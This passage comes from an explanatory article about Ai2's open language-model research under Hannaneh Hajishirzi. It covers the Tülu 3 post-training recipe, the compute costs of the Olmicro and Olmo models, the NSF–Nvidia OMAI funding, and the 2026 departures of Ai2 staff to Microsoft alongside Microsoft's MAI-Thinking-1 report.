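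The second step trains the model on preferences. According to *Open training recipes for reasoning in language models*, a set of notes on the Berkeley lecture, the team collected four responses to each request from a mix of weak and strong models, including Tülu 3 itself. GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instructions. The team used these ratings to create pairs of responses for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored about 1% higher in the team's comparisons, but the team chose DPO because it needed less memory and ran faster.

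The third step, which does use PPO, is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In the usual version, a second model scores each response, and too much training against those scores can make the first model worse at the actual task. Tülu 3 replaces the scoring model with a simple check. "Did you get it correctly or not? If yes, then you boost that," Hajishirzi explained in The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Tulu 3 to Unlock the Open-Source Post-Training Black Box* (2024). For a mathematics problem, the program checks only the final answer against the known one. For a request with several conditions, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword, it counts how many the response meets.

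Developers can adapt the recipe to their needs. Hajishirzi told Tech Brew that a company might train a model to answer science questions and pay less attention to safety if the model were just for its own staff.

Sophie Lebrecht, then Ai2's chief operating officer, went further than Hajishirzi and told The Letter Two that "now anybody can post-train a model as good as the closed-sourced ones". The recipe doesn't support that, because the first Tülu 3 models started from Meta's Llama, which Meta had already paid to pre-train. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wrote the worked solutions, and OpenAI's did the rating. A small group can follow the recipe cheaply because companies with far more computing have done the most expensive parts. This works well for a university lab, but makes it dependent on the companies whose secrecy Hajishirzi objects to.

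Post-training also takes a lot of compute, though less than pretraining. When Ai2 applied the recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters, it needed 256 GPUs in parallel, and the cost limited how many settings it could try, according to TechTarget's *Ai2's new model more open than DeepSeek*. Olmo 3 32B is much smaller, but the team still tried four learning rates for its supervised step, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comparison would take more than a year on four H100s. According to the notes from Berkeley, the third step works better on larger, stronger models, which small groups are least able to run.

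The Tülu 3 recipe has also aged. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lists it as typical of 2024. Reinforcement learning on reasoning became the main focus in 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. The older recipes won't be much use unless Ai2 keeps publishing new ones.

### What four GPUs can do

Danqi Chen, a Princeton computer scientist, has proposed a more modest role for academics. In a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering, she argued that they should evaluate companies' large models and train small ones to answer precise questions about how models work.

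Ai2's Olmicro suite is for the second of those jobs. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2, the smallest takes about a day to pre-train on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, and the largest about a week on 128 of them. Few academics have B300s, so the table applies the formula to four H100s at 40% use.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Operations | Time on four H100s |
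|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro, smallest | 275 million | 0.42 trillion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 5 days |
| OLMoE | 1 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 7 months |
| Olmicro, largest | 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 1.6 years |
| First OLMo | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 21 years |

A doctoral student could train the smallest model from scratch several times, changing the data or the method each time. The larger models still take too long to train that way, but the student can start from any of the 1,707 checkpoints Ai2 released with the suite and run only the part of training that matters to the experiment. Ai2 also found that post-training made even the smallest models much better at mathematics for relatively little computing.

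Small models are useful stand-ins only if larger ones behave the same way. Within the suite they do, since a trend line through the average scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest Olmicro has less than a tenth of the parameters of Olmo 3 32B, and some individual skills may not follow the smooth trend in average scores.

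## Can a nonprofit sustain this work, and what does her move to Microsoft show?

University groups can train small models themselves, but someone else has to pay for the large ones. Ai2 argues that a nonprofit should train them and publish everything, so that other researchers don't have to repeat the work. Hajishirzi herself has made only parts of this argument, when she spoke of narrowing the gap between public and private research and of informing other developers.

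Her colleagues have gone further. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive from July 2023 to March 2026, called fully open AI "a necessity" in an announcement by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Noah Smith warned that access to advanced AI was "increasingly concentrated among a small number of companies".

Ai2 also argues that open research saves money, because companies spend much of their compute on experiments that outsiders never see, and other labs have to pay to learn the same lessons. It estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. If that share held for Olmo 3 32B, whose final training cost about $2.75 million, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. A lab that started from the published recipe could avoid some of the other $12 million. But the 82% estimate comes from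 Ai2's internal research, and other labs would save money only if they wanted to build something similar.

This is a good argument for publishing, but it applies to anyone who trains a model, including a company. A nonprofit has no product to protect, which makes it easier to give everything away, but it also has no product to sell. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out that open-source software runs mostly on donated labour, whereas training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. He asks, "Where will this funding come from?" Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

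### What OMAI pays for

Ai2's biggest answer to that question so far is OMAI (Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science). In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million to the five-year project and Nvidia added $77 million. NSF gave much the same reason as Ai2, that powerful models now cost more to create and study than university labs can afford, which limits what academics can investigate.

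Ai2 (2025) named Smith as principal investigator and Hajishirzi as co-principal investigator for the University of Washington. The universities of Hawai'i at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico each had a co-principal investigator too.

The project aims to build a set of fully open models that handle images as well as text and are trained on scientific data and papers. NSF wants scientists to use them to analyse research faster, write code, produce charts and connect new findings to old ones. The first applications are finding new materials, predicting what proteins do, and fixing weaknesses in language models. NSF also wants the project to train people outside the usual technology hubs.

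Ai2 announced on 7 May 2026 that the project's computing cluster was online, almost nine months after the award. The cluster uses Nvidia's B300 systems, and the cloud company Cirrascale manages it. By then Ai2 had credited OMAI with several models, including Olmo Hybrid, which combines the attention layers of a standard language model with simpler layers that need less computation on long texts. Ai2 says Olmo Hybrid matches earlier models with much less training data and is about twice as efficient in some cases.

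OMAI isn't really philanthropy, since taxpayers provide about half the money and Nvidia, which makes the GPUs, provides the rest. Artzi suggests that Nvidia gains when many organisations train models and none of them is big enough to design its own chips. This funding doesn't make OMAI's models less open, but it means Ai2 relies on a company with its own reasons for supporting openness, and those could change.

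### The departures of 2026

Ai2 announced Farhadi's exit on 12 March 2026, after he and Bill Hilf, the board's chair, had discussed it for about six months. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over as interim chief executive. Hilf said that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded and that OMAI would go ahead.

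Hajishirzi was still representing Ai2 the following week, when she sat on the Nvidia panel on 18 March and voiced her worry about closed labs. Within a week, GeekWire reported that she was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team along with Farhadi, Lebrecht and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. She, Farhadi and Krishna kept their university posts.

Hajishirzi doesn't seem to have explained the move in public. Farhadi wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft offered a chance to go "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, praised Hajishirzi as one of the most cited researchers in her field. GeekWire's explanation, which may be right, is that Microsoft could give the researchers the resources to build models at a much larger scale.

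GeekWire also reported that Ai2's main backer, once Paul Allen's company and later his estate, is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. Unnamed sources told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its annual grant to the whole institute with money for individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models, and said the new funding environment had played a part in the exits. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

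At least one of the fund's choices fits the unnamed sources' account. The fund supports a project, described in the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*, to build AI models, datasets and tools for designing biological systems. (The Allen Institute is separate from Ai2.) This is applied work, but the models will be open, so the fund may be losing interest in general-purpose models without opposing openness.

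By May, at least ten former Ai2 employees were at Microsoft, including Dirk Groeneveld, the first author of the original OLMo paper. GeekWire said the group included the core of the OLMo effort. Ai2 called the exits "a small number of departures". Ten is a small share of about 200 people, but losing them is a big loss for one project if they ran it.

Ai2 kept some of the team's leaders. Smith stayed and still leads OMAI. Iz Beltagy, the OLMo paper's second author, had left Ai2 earlier and has returned as research lead of the Olmo team.

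It is unclear whether Hajishirzi is still a co-principal investigator on OMAI. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page listed her as one in a version that includes news from March 2026. In May, Ai2 mentioned a co-principal investigator at the University of Washington but gave no name. She held the role through the university, where she is still a professor, so she may well have kept it.

### What Ai2 can still build

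Ai2 has continued to release open work. On 30 November 2026, it announced four releases for that week: the Olmicro suite of small models, agents for deep research, agents for navigating the web, and a multimodal model with new spatial abilities. It also said outside researchers had used its earlier releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

Ai2 is also applying OLMo to biology. The job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* describes CellOLMo, a collaboration with the Allen Institute. The researchers will combine an open language model with measurements of gene activity in single brain cells, beginning with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. They want to know whether a model that has learned biology from text makes better predictions than one trained only on molecular data. Ai2 plans to release the models and code.

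All this is good evidence that Ai2 still believes in openness, but weaker evidence that it can replace Olmo 3 32B, which the old team finished before leaving and which is far larger than any Olmicro model. Beltagy says the team plans to work on larger-scale pre-training. A strong successor to Olmo 3 would be a much better answer to the doubters than a suite of small models.

Hilf is surely right about the most expensive models. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft pre-trained its latest base model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about 14.6 million GPU-hours on newer chips than Olmo 3 32B used, and more than ten times as many hours. Even at $2 an hour, the price the Olmo team assumed for its older GPUs, the run would cost about $29 million, close to OMAI's entire average annual budget of about $30 million.

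A nonprofit with OMAI's grant could probably train a model the size of Olmo 3 32B every couple of years. Each would take an estimated $15 million in all, about half a year of OMAI's budget, which also has to cover image models, university teams and everything else the project has promised. Keeping people who know how to train such models may be harder, because Microsoft and other companies want to hire them.

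### What Microsoft publishes

Since Hajishirzi joined, Microsoft has published a lot about how it trains its models but mostly hasn't published the models themselves. The main example is *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages published in June and credited to "The Microsoft AI Team". It appeared only about ten weeks after the news of her move, so it isn't much evidence of her influence or views.

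MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model that uses about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,000 GPUs. By the same rule of thumb, this took about six times as many operations as training Olmo 3 32B. The report gives the layout of the network at eight sizes and describes the sources of the training text.

It also explains how the team chose between designs. The team trained each candidate at several sizes and fitted a curve showing how the baseline design's error fell as its training compute rose. It used the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match a candidate, then divided that by the compute the candidate had used. A ratio above 1 favours the candidate. In one test, the team put mixture-of-experts networks in every layer instead of every second layer. With compute measured in operations,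 two versions scored 0.94 and 1.03, about as good as the baseline. Measured in training time, they scored only 0.73 and 0.82, and the team kept the baseline.

This is the kind of lesson that Ai2 says other labs shouldn't have to spend resources relearning. A university group can use it without Microsoft's weights, but has to trust Microsoft's reported result because it can't rerun the test on the same data.

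Microsoft offers the model through Foundry, its platform for business customers, where a public preview was available by August, so it is a closed model in the usual sense. According to *MAI (Microsoft)*, an online reference page from systems-analysis.ru, outsiders could not download the weights of most of Microsoft's other current MAI models either. The main exception is MAI-DS-R1, from 2025, which Microsoft made by further training a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of MAI-Thinking-1's training text is under licence, so Microsoft couldn't simply publish all of it. The *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* also omits smaller details such as training time, where the entry reads that the provider "has not supplied this information".

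Microsoft writes in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) that it has to account for "what shaped a model" to understand the model's behaviour fully. Hajishirzi said almost the same thing about data when Ai2 launched OLMo. However, only Microsoft's staff, not outside researchers, can look at the company's data.

The sharpest criticism of Microsoft AI's attitude to research comes from John Langford, who helped set up the Microsoft Research lab AI Frontiers in 2023. Microsoft moved the lab, which had about 50 people, into Microsoft AI in September 2026, and he left. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he blames leaders who came from the start-up Inflection. "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research," he writes. He accepts that bigger models are better and that the returns to scale are easier to predict, but he complains that Microsoft AI wouldn't seriously consider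 new ideas that might deliver the same ability with much less computing.

Langford has a stake in this because one of his examples is a design he helped invent. In the paper on that design, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), small models with one billion parameters did as well, or nearly as well, as standard ones trained on about 50% more text. "Aggressively not research" still seems too strong for a company that tests its design choices as carefully as Microsoft AI describes. But those tests mostly help it scale up known methods, which is close to Langford's complaint.

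Microsoft said on a page it updated on 14 September that AI Frontiers would continue its research on agents and models within Microsoft AI. The page predates Langford's post by almost two months, so it isn't a reply to him.

Langford criticizes the Inflection group and does not mention Hajishirzi. Farhadi, who came from Ai2, was leading the Superintelligence team by August, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Langford's account still suggests that moving to a large company may not solve the compute problem. He says that a shortage of compute was often a severe bottleneck for AI Frontiers, even inside Microsoft.

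### If Ai2 cannot keep up

Hajishirzi's main claim is that science needs open models. Her move to Microsoft doesn't affect whether that is true. Outsiders could have searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions no matter where she worked.

Her move is more relevant to the claim that a nonprofit can keep building competitive models. One professor's change of job would be weak evidence against that claim, but the loss of ten people, especially alongside Hilf's remarks about cost, suggests that a nonprofit will struggle to compete at the frontier. If science does need open models, that is a reason to look for other ways to pay for them.

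Companies and governments are the obvious candidates to fund this work. Artzi thinks China probably supports its open-model developers as industrial policy, though he admits this is partly speculation. He also says some open models may depend on learning from the outputs of closed ones, in which case the companies behind the closed models are paying for part of the open models' development. Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe depends on such outputs too.

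But Artzi is writing about open weights, and most of these developers don't publish their training data. Their models would meet only some of the demands Hajishirzi made of OpenAI in 2025. A researcher who wants to search the training text still needs Ai2 or a similar organization.

How competitive that model has to be depends on the research. Ai2's existing models are good enough for studying contamination or the order in which skills appear, and Ai2 can probably keep supporting such work as long as OMAI lasts, even if companies get further ahead.
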